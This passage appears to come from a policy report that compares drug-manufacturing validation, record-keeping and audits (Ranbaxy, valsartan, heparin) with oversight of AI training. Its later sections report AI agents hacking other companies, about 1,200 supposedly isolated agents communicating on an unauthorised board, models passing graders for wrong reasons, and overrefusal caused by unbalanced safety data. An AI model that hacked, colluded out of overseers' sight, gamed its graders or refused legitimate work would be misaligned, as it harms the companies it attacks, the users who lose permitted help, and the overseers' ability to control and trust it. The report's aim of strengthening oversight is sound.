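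Sterile manufacturing still goes wrong. About 13% of the alerts in fiscal year 2025, or roughly 530, concerned contamination or sterility. The FDA also examined the factory problems that had led it to hold up drug applications. Poor control of microbes, which includes inadequate validation of sterile processes, was one of the three most common citations.

### What experts thought validation was worth

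In autumn 2001 the Delphi survey asked 36 specialists from industry, regulators and universities in ten European countries for their opinions on validation. After seeing the results, 28 of them answered a second round of questions. None thought validation was merely a legal requirement with no benefit to the manufacturer. They agreed that it made patients safer and reduced rejected batches, reprocessing and retesting. But they were divided on whether it was a bureaucratic exercise, and half doubted that it let a firm save money by testing the finished product less.

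About half of the participants came from Finland, and people willing to fill in two questionnaires on validation probably think it matters. Their answers also suggest that firms may not be choosing the right processes to validate. Common sense was the most popular way of choosing, and 43% of participants did not know failure mode and effect analysis, a standard method for ranking what could go wrong.

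FDA veterans disagreed too. Richard Williams, a former inspector who went to work for Richardson-Merrell, was sure that GMP had made drugs more reliable. Arthur Beebe, who stayed at the agency, recalled in an interview quoted by Junod that "the big drug problems came much later on after GMP's were promulgated". Both could be right, since the industry was growing and inspectors were checking more closely.

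John Sharp, a British medicines inspector and persistent critic of American validation, argued in the 1990s that the need for validation should increase with the harm a process failure could do, and decrease with the quality of the product's design and the control of its raw materials. His rule fits the evidence fairly well, because a contaminated drip is very dangerous and sterility tests are poor at detecting the contamination.

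### Failures under mature rules

Three later disasters show more clearly what validation can and cannot prevent.

In 2012, the **New England Compounding Center**, a Massachusetts pharmacy, sold steroid injections contaminated with mould. By the official count in 2013, 753 people in 20 states had fallen ill and 64 had died. The company was supposed to prepare medicines for individual prescriptions but shipped vials across the country like a manufacturer. State investigators found that it had sterilised products for less than the minimum time, had not properly validated its autoclaves, and had shipped some vials before the sterility results came back. The company lacked validation, which works well against this kind of hazard. Because it was a pharmacy, it had largely escaped the GMP rules for drug makers. In 2013 Congress created a category of large compounders that must follow GMP, though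 the FDA leaves them out of the counts in its quality report.

**Heparin (2008).** Manufacturers extract heparin, a blood thinner, from pig intestines. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheaper substance similar enough to heparin to pass the standard tests of the time. Some patients had severe allergic reactions or a sudden drop in blood pressure. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths among such patients, although it could not tie each one to the contaminant. The agency had approved the Chinese plant without inspecting it, after confusing it with another factory. When inspectors visited after the reactions, they found that the plant had not shown that its process removed impurities. Its validation was therefore inadequate, but even a sound study would probably have covered only the impurities the firm expected, and so would have missed a fake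 that could pass the test.

**Valsartan (2018).** Several years earlier, the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai had changed how it made this blood-pressure drug to raise the yield and cut costs. Under the new method, traces of an amine from a solvent could react with nitrite, which the company used to destroy a leftover reagent. The reaction produced NDMA, a nitrosamine that probably causes cancer in humans. The specification set no limit for NDMA, and the routine tests did not cover it. The contamination came to light only after a customer asked about an unexplained peak in a test result. The FDA later faulted the company for not properly assessing whether the change could create such impurities, but regulators had accepted the new process too. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer. The firm had change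 control and a process that met its specification, but neither revealed the hazard, and running the process consistently only made the contamination more consistent.

Once somebody identifies a hazard, firms can usually control it. After tests found too much benzene in some sunscreens and other aerosols, the FDA warned manufacturers and then had 189 products tested. The highest result was 1.0 part per million, below the usual limit of 2. The FDA doesn't report an earlier survey that used the same method, so it is unclear how much the levels had fallen.

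But identifying a hazard doesn't prevent harm if firms skip the check. In 2022 and 2023, children in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan died after taking medicines contaminated with diethylene glycol (the poison in the 1937 elixir) or a related poison. Afterward, the FDA again stressed that manufacturers should test every container of high-risk ingredients instead of trusting the supplier's certificate.

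### How good were validated processes?

By the early 2000s, critics complained that drug factories still ran worse processes than factories making far less important goods. *The Wall Street Journal* said they were well behind makers of potato chips and laundry soap. Engineers usually express this complaint in sigmas.

A process's sigma level is the number of standard deviations between its target and the limits in the specification. Suppose a tablet should contain 100 milligrams of a drug and the specification allows between 95 and 105. If the standard deviation is 2 milligrams, each limit is 2.5 standard deviations from the target, so the process runs at 2.5 sigma. To reach six sigma, the firm would have to reduce the standard deviation to about 0.83 milligrams.

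Turning a sigma level into a defect rate requires an assumption about drift. If the tablets average exactly 100 milligrams and follow a bell curve, about 1.2% will fall outside the limits at 2.5 sigma. The usual conversion assumes that the average will drift by 1.5 standard deviations. A drift of that size, to 103 milligrams, would put about 16% of the tablets above the upper limit. The six-sigma rate of 3.4 defects per million, given in EBSCO's *Six Sigma*, assumes the same drift.

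Vase (2007), in *Achieving Six Sigma Quality in Medical Device Manufacturing*, puts drug production at 2.5 sigma, or about 150,000 defects per million. Released drugs reach 5 sigma, or about 200 defects per million, because firms test heavily and sort out the bad units. Sorting works only for faults that a firm can detect without destroying the product, such as a chipped tablet. If these figures are even roughly right, they are awkward for supporters of validation, which was supposed to make firms rely less on testing the finished product.

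The figures are best read as informed guesses. Vase took them from an IBM study. *The History of OPEX in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Friedli and Werani, 2013) gives a range of 2 to 3 sigma and traces it to G. K. Raju, who ran a pharmaceutical manufacturing programme at MIT. Raju told the FDA's panel in May 2003 that his ranking of the industry was a personal opinion, based on 15 years of studying many companies. In 2015, BCG's *Raising the Bar on Biopharma Manufacturing Quality* still used an "estimated level" of 2.5. None of these sources presents measurements from a representative sample of factories.

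Raju's explanation, which is more useful than the number, describes five levels of knowledge about a process. At the first level, a firm can say what it did, for example that it mixed the ingredients in a blender for 15 minutes and met the specification. At the second, it knows how the steps fit together. At the third it knows what causes the results, at the fourth the mechanism, and at the fifth the basic science. Raju thought that GMP asked for the second level and that most of the industry had stopped there, though he was almost certain that the industry's products were safe and effective. In his account, the rules had produced well-documented processes that firms did not understand well enough to improve.

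Vase makes a related criticism of the traditional three validation batches. Firms made them one after another, under conditions that varied little, with help from experts who watched but would not be there during normal production. Firms then tried to keep the process the same, even though equipment wears out and raw materials vary.

Lawrence Yu of the FDA told Pharmaceutical Technology that drug companies had concentrated on discovering new drugs and had few economic incentives to invest in manufacturing quality.

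### The FDA's reform of 2002–04

The FDA's scientific advisers discussed these problems at a meeting in late 2001. Two consultants from PricewaterhouseCoopers told them that the status quo was "untenable" and that the industry's usual measures hid poor performance. One cause, they said, was that companies transferred processes to the factory before fully understanding them. Friedli and Werani report that the agency was also struggling with a growing number of requests to change approved processes.

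In August 2002 the FDA announced a two-year review of drug manufacturing rules. It wanted firms to adopt new technology and modern quality management, and its own staff to concentrate on the greatest risks. As part of this, it encouraged manufacturers to take measurements during production, such as tracking how well a powder is mixing instead of blending it for a fixed time and testing the tablets later. Ajaz Hussain, one of the officials in charge, told the 2003 panel that a firm that could show it understood its process would count as a lower risk. As an incentive, the FDA hoped to let such firms make more changes without waiting for approval.

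The review ended in September 2004 and led, among other things, to the 2011 guidance on validation, which starts with process design. The reform kept validation but asked firms to understand their processes better and rely less on repetition. Its effect on drug reliability is as hard to establish as that of the original rules. BCG's figure for 2015 was no better than the estimates from before the reform, but these figures are too rough to show that nothing changed.

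### Known and unknown hazards in training

The drug evidence supports validation as a way to control known hazards in a stable process. Graders that can read a model's chain of thought are a hazard of this type. Developers know about it and can easily test for it, so a validated process should prevent most cases, much as a properly run autoclave would probably have prevented the deaths from mouldy steroids.

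The valsartan case more closely resembles the unbalanced safety datasets that caused Anthropic's models to refuse legitimate research requests, even though every example in them was harmless. Frontier developers change their pipelines for every model, so they have more opportunities than Huahai did to introduce a hazard that nobody has written down. Change control can make people look for hazards, but it can't identify the hazards for them. Developers therefore also need people who will follow up odd results that no specification covers, as Huahai's customer did.

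The heparin contamination may be the most worrying precedent. Somebody had to choose a contaminant that would pass the test, whereas RL can produce a model that passes for the wrong reasons without anyone intending to cheat, because it rewards whatever the grader accepts.

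## Whether records and audits show what was done

Inspectors mostly read the manufacturer's records and rarely watch workers make a drug, so rules about the process work only if the records are true and informative. Many firms compiled complete validation files without learning much about their processes, and some filled their records with invented data.

### Files that proved little

Margetts and Lundsberg-Nielsen recall, as Gorsky does, that most drug makers treated validation as three batches and a write-up. Three batches prove little, and they prove even less if the firm only wants a complete file, because the firm then has no reason to ask why one batch nearly failed.

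In the mid-1990s some companies wrote qualification documents for new equipment that did not refer to any specification. A signed and dated entry might show that a mixer turned at 30 revolutions per minute, but not whether that was the right speed. An inspector could confirm every entry without learning whether the mixer was fit for its job. An AI developer would leave the same gap in its records if it logged every score on a safety test but never decided which score would stop a release.

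Inspectors can expose this by asking about something the file was not written to cover. In the early 1990s, an inspector stopped an audit at Margetts's own company because the staff could not show that the factory was using the same process that had made the drug for its clinical trials.

### Documents written by an AI agent

In October 2025, FDA inspectors visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The firm had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and master production records, and had sold its products without validating its manufacturing process. When the inspectors pointed out the missing validation, the firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent "never told" it, according to FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The inspectors also found insects, leaves and filth in the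 building, and found that the firm had released products without testing them for microbes.

The FDA cited Purolea because nobody there had made sure the documents were accurate and met the rules. It did not object to the use of AI as such. The company has stopped making drugs. If it starts again, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear whatever an AI agent produces for GMP purposes. The law firm DLA Piper, in *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), describes this as the first time the FDA has cited a drug maker for improper reliance on AI.

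One badly run company doesn't show how common this is, but AI clearly makes ritual compliance easier. A firm once needed someone who knew the rules to write plausible master records, and that person would probably have known about validation. AI developers will have a related problem as they hand more work to AI systems. A human signature on a training record adds little assurance if the signer could not have noticed what was missing.

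### What Ranbaxy faked

On 13 May 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to seven felonies. The company agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. This was the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer up to then, according to *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013).

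Several of the charges concerned stability tests, which show how long a drug lasts. A manufacturer keeps samples in a chamber at a set temperature and humidity, and tests them at intervals such as three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy admitted running some tests weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. It also ran tests meant for different months on the same day or within a few days of each other. Tests run on the same day measure a drug at only one age, so they cannot show how fast it deteriorates. Ranbaxy kept samples awaiting tests in a refrigerator at 4°C, where drugs generally deteriorate more slowly than in a warmer chamber.

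The company also admitted selling drugs after they had failed tests. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* reports that a batch of Sotret, an acne drug, failed a test in January 2003 and Ranbaxy kept distributing it in the United States for another 13 months.

The wider allegations come mainly from *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), a *Fortune* investigation based on more than 1,000 confidential company documents and interviews with current and former employees. An internal report found that Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products it had sold in Brazil since 2000. According to a slide shown to directors in 2004, more than 200 products in more than 40 countries had some fabricated data. Staff described colleagues backdating a written procedure and leaving it overnight in a steam room to make the paper look old. The civil settlement did not establish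 liability for anything beyond the guilty plea, and prosecutors charged no executives.

In the late 1980s, several generic drug companies invented data and bribed FDA officials. The agency responded by requiring three large "exhibit" batches before it would approve a generic drug. According to former employees, Ranbaxy sometimes tested small research batches instead and presented them to the FDA as exhibit batches. For some studies, it allegedly tested the brand-name drug in place of its own.

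### How the fraud came out

The first sign came in 2004, when World Health Organization inspectors visited Vimta, a laboratory that had tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs, and found identical results for different patients. Vimta says it carried out the studies properly and did not intend them for use outside India. Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked an employee, Dinesh Thakur, to find out how far the problem went. Kumar took the findings to a committee of the board and resigned within two days, after the directors showed little interest in fixing the problem. Thakur left the following April.

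In August 2005 Thakur wrote to several regulators under a pseudonym and got no answer. He then wrote to the head of the FDA, whose staff called him. Ten days after the call, the agency announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy HIV drug for children. An official told Thakur that the approval had come before he made contact, and that only proof of fraud could reverse it.

FDA officials found Thakur credible. In October they requested urgent inspections and advised the inspectors to collect documents the same day they requested them, because Thakur had said Ranbaxy forged papers overnight. But the agency followed its usual practice for foreign plants and told Ranbaxy about the inspections almost three months ahead. Thakur heard from former colleagues that senior managers were camped at the factories, producing records inspectors might want.

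The FDA inspected Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant in December 2004 and passed it. In February 2006, during a five-day inspection, inspectors found that staff routinely discarded raw data and that stability chambers were full of samples with no logbook to identify them. This time they had Thakur's information and knew where to look.

Other auditors, hired by Ranbaxy as consultants, had identified GMP and stability-testing problems sooner, in 2003 and again in 2005, but the company continued anyway. The FDA did not block imports from Paonta Sahib and a second plant until September 2008. The ban covered 30 products, 11 of which the agency had approved after Thakur first contacted it. In February 2009, the agency announced that it had stopped reviewing applications from Paonta Sahib because of falsified data (FDA, 2009).

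Tests of finished drugs had delayed the FDA's action against Ranbaxy. Its commissioner told Congress that the agency had left the company's products on sale because the samples it tested met their specifications. Eban points out that this was not quite true, since the agency's own tests had shown Ranbaxy's Sotret deteriorating too quickly.

In January 2012, Ranbaxy accepted court supervision under a decree that required independent audits. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists violations of that decree at two further plants, in September 2013 and January 2014.

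### Making records harder to fake

Regulators had worried about electronic records well before Ranbaxy's plea. ISPE's *Computers & Data Integrity in Drug Manufacturing*, a history by an engineering society, describes how European guidance recommended computerised audit trails in 1992 and American rules made them compulsory in 1997. In 2003 the FDA let firms decide which systems needed an audit trail, mainly because of the expense.

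The agency grew stricter again in the following decade, and from 2014 it sent more and more warning letters about unreliable data. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists inspectors' findings, including audit trails that staff switched off during the inspection, batch records signed by people who had not done the review, and entries for work that nobody had performed. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) sets out what the agency expects. The guidance is not binding, but much of it explains binding rules.

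An **audit trail** is a secure, computer-generated record of who created, changed or deleted data and when. For example, some laboratory instruments show the amount of each substance as a peak on a graph. An analyst can move the baseline under a peak, which changes the peak's apparent size and the calculated amount. The analyst could keep adjusting the baseline until the sample passed and save only the last version, but an audit trail lets a reviewer see every attempt.

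Firms must also keep original records, or true copies of them. A printed graph may not be enough, because it may leave out the part where a contaminant would appear. Failing results stay in the file even if a proper investigation shows they were wrong. The FDA also objects to "trial" runs on real samples, which some laboratories used to find out whether a batch would pass before running the official test.

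Each entry needs a name and a date. Staff must record work as they do it, not jot results on scrap paper to copy out later. They may not share a login that allows changes to data, because nobody could then tell who made a change. The FDA also recommends that computer system administrators, who could alter the files, not be responsible for the content of the records.

These rules work well against someone who changes a result, but not against someone who records a false one from the start. If an analyst puts a brand-name tablet into the instrument in place of the firm's own, the instrument will measure it correctly and the audit trail will show nothing unusual. Inspectors therefore have to compare the record with other evidence. In 2008 they discovered that supervisors at a unit of Paonta Sahib had signed for manufacturing steps on days they were not at the plant. The FDA also routinely examines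 documents that firms keep for other purposes, such as shipping records, to reconstruct what happened.

Data can also be suspiciously good. Kathy Spreen, who worked in Ranbaxy's American office, was at first impressed that one of its drugs produced almost exactly the same blood levels as the brand-name version. When a second drug matched just as well, she suspected that somebody had made up the data, because even two batches of the same drug vary slightly.

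Pharmaceutical Technology's *Evolving Regulatory Systems Stress Importance of Data Integrity* (2026) describes how European regulators are again tightening their rules, putting more emphasis on audit trails, electronic signatures and system security.

AI developers could borrow the FDA's separation of roles, so that the engineers and AI agents working on a training run cannot edit its log. Each agent would need its own account, for the same reason laboratory staff do. An auditor could also check the log against electricity use or the hours the chips ran.

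### What AI developers must now record

Several new laws and commitments require AI developers to document their work, but they ask for much less detail than a batch record contains.

| Rule | Does it cover how the model was trained? | Who can see the records | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as a description of methods, data and computing | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
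| EU Code of Practice | Partly, but mainly risks, tests and safeguards | The AI Office, with outside evaluators testing the model | None of its own, but breaches may count under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | No, it covers risk management and incidents | The public sees frameworks and reports, and a state agency receives incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, much like SB 53 | The public, and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
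| White House accord | Undecided until the standards appear | Auditors hired by the companies | None, since it is voluntary |

**The EU AI Act** comes closest to regulating the process. *Annex XI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what developers of general-purpose models must document. They must describe their training methods and main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what they designed the model to optimise for. They must also state where the data came from, how they filtered it, how much computing they used and how long training took. Developers of the most capable models must add their evaluation results and, where applicable, details of adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning.

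In a tablet factory, this would be closer to the master record than the batch record. It describes the process the developer designed, but the list doesn't mention rollbacks, interventions or deviations. If a developer didn't know that its graders could see the chain of thought, it could honestly report that they couldn't.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explain that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies, which reduces the company's paperwork. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models.

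Companies that sign the Code of Practice must give regulators a report before they release a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, this report covers risks, safeguards, the model's behaviour and external evaluations, and companies must update it as the risks change. They must also have independent evaluators test the model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company may skip this test if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Outside evaluators would examine the finished model, not the training run.

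In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other companies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month.

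The case concerns escaped agents, not training records, but it may settle how early in a model's development the Commission can examine it. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A broad reading of this exclusion would put much of what happens during training outside the Act until the developer decides to release the model.

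California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law sets up routine inspections, although a state attorney general investigating a violation could demand documents.

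**The White House accord** of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. Unless the standards mention training, a company could pass its audit without showing the auditor any training logs.

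### Reading a report when the scale is secret

Most outsiders still depend on what developers choose to publish. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's account of accidentally grading the chain of thought and described three ways to treat the gaps in such a report.

OpenAI's account looks very reasonable if a reader fills each gap in the company's favour. It looks somewhat weaker if the reader ignores claims made without evidence, because in several places OpenAI's staff said that something was fine without showing why. The reviewer judged the account "absolutely not convincing" if the reader assumes that its authors picked their evidence to persuade.

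The largest gap was the amount of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, which would be 150,000 in a run of 10 million attempts and 15 million in a run of a billion. The larger run would give the model far more opportunity to learn from the fault. An outsider can't tell which size is closer to the truth, so can't compare the run with published experiments on how quickly such training changes a model's reasoning.

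OpenAI states that nearly all its own experiments involved more affected samples. This partly substitutes for the actual counts, but a reader who doubts the statement would need the counts to check it.

The FDA normally assumes that the data in a drug application is truthful. "We depend on that information to be truthful," said Gary Buehler, who ran its generic drugs office for ten years. After the FDA caught Ranbaxy falsifying data, it assumed that data from the company's Paonta Sahib plant could not be trusted. Ranbaxy then had to prove that the data in its applications was truthful before the agency would consider them.

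Commercial secrecy need not prevent checking. Drug makers keep their processes secret too, but they must let the FDA inspect and copy every record that GMP requires, including emails that authorise the release of a batch. A reviewer could see the scale of an AI training run in confidence and publish only a judgement on whether the developer's conclusion holds.

So far, outside reviewers have seen what developers decided to show them. Redwood's researchers received an early draft of OpenAI's account and discussed it with its staff. OpenAI then added answers to all of the researchers' most important questions, which is a benefit of review before publication, but it kept the scale of training secret.

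METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report, and Redwood's reviewer cites that review as an example of the outside accountability developers need. METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It was able to report on the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board (METR, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A reader of a system card could learn far less. But the investigation took place after the incident, and METR had no legal right to the evidence.

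### Audits, surprise visits, residents and whistleblowers

An announced audit is good at finding honest mistakes, because a company cannot hide a fault it does not know about. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally exposed the chain of thought to graders, and a competent auditor who asked to see what the graders received would probably have found the mistake. Announced audits are much worse at finding fraud, because the company has time to prepare its records.

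It also matters who receives the auditor's report. Ranbaxy's consultants found serious problems three years before the FDA did, but they worked for Ranbaxy. The company later claimed that another consultant's audits were confidential, and in 2008 federal prosecutors went to court to get them. Serious findings by the auditors hired under the White House accord could also stay inside the company unless the auditors have a duty to report them to somebody outside it.

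Unannounced inspections give plants less chance to prepare. At the time of the Ranbaxy case, the FDA inspected American plants without warning for up to six weeks, but it gave foreign plants weeks of notice and sometimes stayed less than a week. It also inspected 40% of domestic plants in 2009 but only 11% of foreign ones. For AI training, surprise visits matter less than unexpected requests for records. A regulator could give a developer only hours to hand over everything the graders received in one environment on one day. If the developer had already sealed its logs against changes, it would have little chance to tidy them.

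A resident inspector can watch people make decisions, which helps fill in the parts of a record that software can't supply. When engineers rewind a training run, a resident could ask them why before they have agreed on a neat explanation. But being present is not enough. At Abbott, inspectors missed the contamination over nearly a year of inspections. A resident at an AI developer would need the technical knowledge to ask the right questions, and few people with that knowledge work for governments.

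Whistleblowers already know which records are false. Thakur's team produced its first findings on several of Ranbaxy's markets in ten days, after years of inspections and audits had failed to stop the fraud. But whistleblowing was slow and hard on Thakur. He says the company planted evidence that he had looked at pornography at work, and he paid for a guard outside his home. The guilty plea came nearly eight years after his first letter, and he then received about $48.6 million from the settlement.

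The law can make this easier. The FDA expects firms to formally investigate any tip about falsified records, whoever it comes from. SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections help only if a person knows what happened. Ranbaxy's fraud involved so many employees that it was common knowledge among senior managers. If AI agents come to run most of the training and write most of the records, a serious fault might have no human witness.

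## What validation cost, and how it slowed change

Estimates of the cost of GMP vary widely, mainly because they include different things. The FDA usually counted only the cost a new rule would add to most firms' existing practices. Companies, when asked, pointed to underused factories and batches they had to throw away.

### What the FDA counted

The FDA published its conclusion that the 1978 rule would have no major economic impact but kept the analysis in a file at its hearing clerk's office.

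The FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice; Proposed Amendment of Certain Requirements for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1996) would have added a section on process validation to the rules. Using data from a contractor, Eastern Research Group, the agency estimated that the proposal would cost the whole industry a one-time $2.9 million. Spread over five years, this was $60 to $450 a year for an establishment with fewer than 100 employees, and $175 to $600 a year for one with 250 or more.

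The figures are this small because the FDA believed that most firms already did what the proposal required. It expected the rest to spend money mainly on writing or revising procedures. Its table of paperwork hours has no line for the new validation section, yet in the same document the FDA complains that inspectors still found firms that had never validated some of their products. Validating even one product would have cost such a firm far more than $600, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of validation itself.

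Cost estimates also depend on who makes them. When the FDA proposed GMP rules for dietary supplements, it expected testing of finished products to cost $24 million a year. A trade group put the figure at $245 million, according to Pink Sheet's *GMP Product Testing Will Cost 10 Times More Than FDA Projects*. The agency had to justify its rule and the trade group wanted a weaker one, so the true cost may well lie between the two estimates.

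The consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers put quality control at more than 20% of manufacturing costs. This includes testing that a careful manufacturer would do anyway, so validation accounts for some unknown part of it. PricewaterhouseCoopers also found that firms expected to scrap or rework 5% to 10% of what they made, a cost that better processes should reduce.

In a 2011 survey presented in Macher's *Business Case for Quality*, the 62 respondents reported compliance costs that varied widely between firms. Firms that reacted to problems tended to pay more than firms that tried to prevent them.

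### The paperwork and the work

The FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2005) gives the clearest estimate of the cost of documentation alone. The agency calculated that 4,184 manufacturers spent 848,625 hours a year on the records that GMP requires, or about 203 hours each. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is roughly $10,000 a year per manufacturer. Batch records took the most time, at 209,200 hours.

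This estimate is probably too low. The FDA assumed that an average manufacturer filled in 25 batch records a year and spent two hours on each. But one generic drug company had been making more than 100 batches a year of a single product, according to the FDA's *Pharmaceutical Industry Cost Savings Through Use of the Scale-up and Post-Approval Change* (1998), which drew on interviews with six drug companies. Even ten times the FDA's estimate would be only about one full-time employee per manufacturer.

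The work being recorded cost much more than the record-keeping. The FDA allowed one hour for recording the investigation of a discrepancy, whereas the 1998 study put the cost of investigating a failure at $5,000. Testing the shelf life of one batch cost $10,000 to $15,000. One company budgeted $3 million to move five products to another factory. Its regulatory staff typically needed about 80 hours to prepare a request for FDA approval.

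The two kinds of cost can be hard to separate. The engineering society ISPE ran a pilot in which drug makers reported 16 quality measures. ISPE estimated that a similar national programme would cost about $75,000 a year per company, or $35 million in total, according to FDAnews' *ISPE*. The total rose above $100 million once ISPE included new computer systems, management meetings and checks on the data.

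Margetts and Lundsberg-Nielsen complain that "document-heavy" validation has huge costs and wastes time. They describe a less burdensome approach in which engineers test everything when they install new equipment, but only the tests of features that could affect the product, about a tenth of the total, have to meet the formal standard for qualification. The quality unit approves the overall plan and the final report and leaves the rest to the engineers.

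### Why firms kept old methods

A firm that wants to improve an approved process needs evidence that the new version works, and often permission too. US rules require the firm to notify the FDA of each change to each condition in its approved application, according to slides from the Association for Accessible Medicines (2025), the generic drug makers' trade group.

In 1995 the FDA issued guidance on changes to ordinary tablets and capsules, known as SUPAC (scale-up and post-approval changes). A firm could make a minor change and report it in its annual report. It could make a moderate change as soon as it had filed a notice. It still had to wait for approval before making a major change, which the 1998 study assumed would take six months.

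That study estimated that the easier rules would save the industry $70.7 million on changes made in 1997. Only $0.7 million of this came from less paperwork. About $23 million came from selling test batches that would otherwise have come too close to their expiry date while the firm waited. Another $23 million came from closing factories or consolidating production sooner. The FDA warned that these figures were very uncertain, since they depended on a few interviews and many assumptions. But the gap between the cost of waiting and the cost of paperwork is so large that even big errors would not change which was greater.

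One generic drug maker was moving production to a new site and wanted to replace its very old ribbon blenders with modern ones. The new blenders would have made the whole move a major change that needed prior approval, so the company found and installed more ribbon blenders, even though few drug makers still bought them and they were hard to validate.

Changes also tend to lead to other changes. When the same company tried to alter an inactive ingredient, the tablet's weight changed, so it needed a new specification, which again required prior approval. The company was also stuck with an outdated manual method of wetting powder, because a modern spray would have used too little liquid to stay within the limit.

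Under these rules, companies benefit from keeping their applications vague. One company explained that its applications from the 1970s and 1980s gave little detail about equipment, so it could update the equipment and tell the FDA in the next annual report. Newer applications gave more detail, which left less room for such changes. The production managers whom Margetts and Lundsberg-Nielsen remember resisting detail were therefore protecting a valuable freedom to make changes.

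Unclear rules also add costs. The company with the less detailed old applications thought it could use the faster route for four products but feared the FDA would disagree, so it also made enough extra batches to support full applications. It later estimated that it could have saved more than $250,000 by trusting the guidance.

### Approval was only part of the problem

The six companies did not blame slow change entirely on the FDA. Three said the easier rules had slightly increased their willingness or ability to adopt new technology, and the other three saw essentially no effect. One said that validating a process change usually cost more than getting regulatory approval for it. Several thought their American factories were as modern as those abroad.

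Old drugs often sold too little to justify validating improvements to how they were made. Suppose a better blender saves $20,000 a year and costs $100,000 to validate. The firm needs five years to recover its money. If the drug sold ten times as much, the blender might save $200,000 a year and the firm would recover the cost in six months. Validation therefore discourages improvements most in products with small sales, even if the regulator approves every change immediately.

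Continuous manufacturing has spread slowly for similar reasons. Ingredients enter one end of a production line and tablets come out the other without stopping, while sensors monitor the mixture. The FDA encouraged this kind of technology in its 2002–04 reforms, but it didn't approve a new drug made this way until 2015, when it approved Vertex's cystic fibrosis treatment Orkambi. In 2016 it first let a company switch an existing product from batch production, Janssen's HIV drug Prezista.

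FDA staff later compared applications and found that continuous ones had won approval somewhat faster than similar batch ones. The continuous applications were few and came mostly from large, capable companies, so the comparison does not prove that the route is easy for everyone, but it suggests that slow American reviews were not the main obstacle. A firm with a working batch factory has already paid for the equipment and the validation. To switch, it must pay for both again, and it may need permission from the regulator in each country where it sells the drug. One large company interviewed for the 1998 study had already ruled out continuous coating for its many older products.

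### Making change easier

Regulators have tried to lower these barriers. Under ICH Q12, an international guideline that the FDA adopted in 2021, a firm and its regulator can agree on "established conditions", the parts of a process that the firm may not change without telling the regulator. The firm can then adjust everything else under its own quality system. The firm and regulator can also agree on a protocol for a future change, which sets out the tests the firm will run and the results it must get. If it gets those results, the firm can usually make the change with less review.

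Both tools require a firm to understand its process well enough to say which details matter. Firms then have less reason to be vague, because they can describe a setting precisely without having to report every adjustment to it.

The older guidance remains alongside the new. In March 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on its SUPAC documents from the 1990s. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on overhaul of its SUPAC guidelines* that the agency asked, among other things, whether ICH Q12 had superseded or conflicted with them. According to RAPS's *Pharma groups say SUPAC guidelines should be updated, better aligned with ICH*, the generic drug makers wanted a single framework to replace all the SUPAC documents, while the brand-name companies' association liked their clear examples and asked the FDA to keep the core.

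Some of the old categories are hard to defend. Under guidance from 1997, a new tablet colour was a major change. RAPS's *Pharma groups suggest changes to FDA's guidance* describes a recent draft that would, under certain conditions, let firms make that change 30 days after filing a notice.

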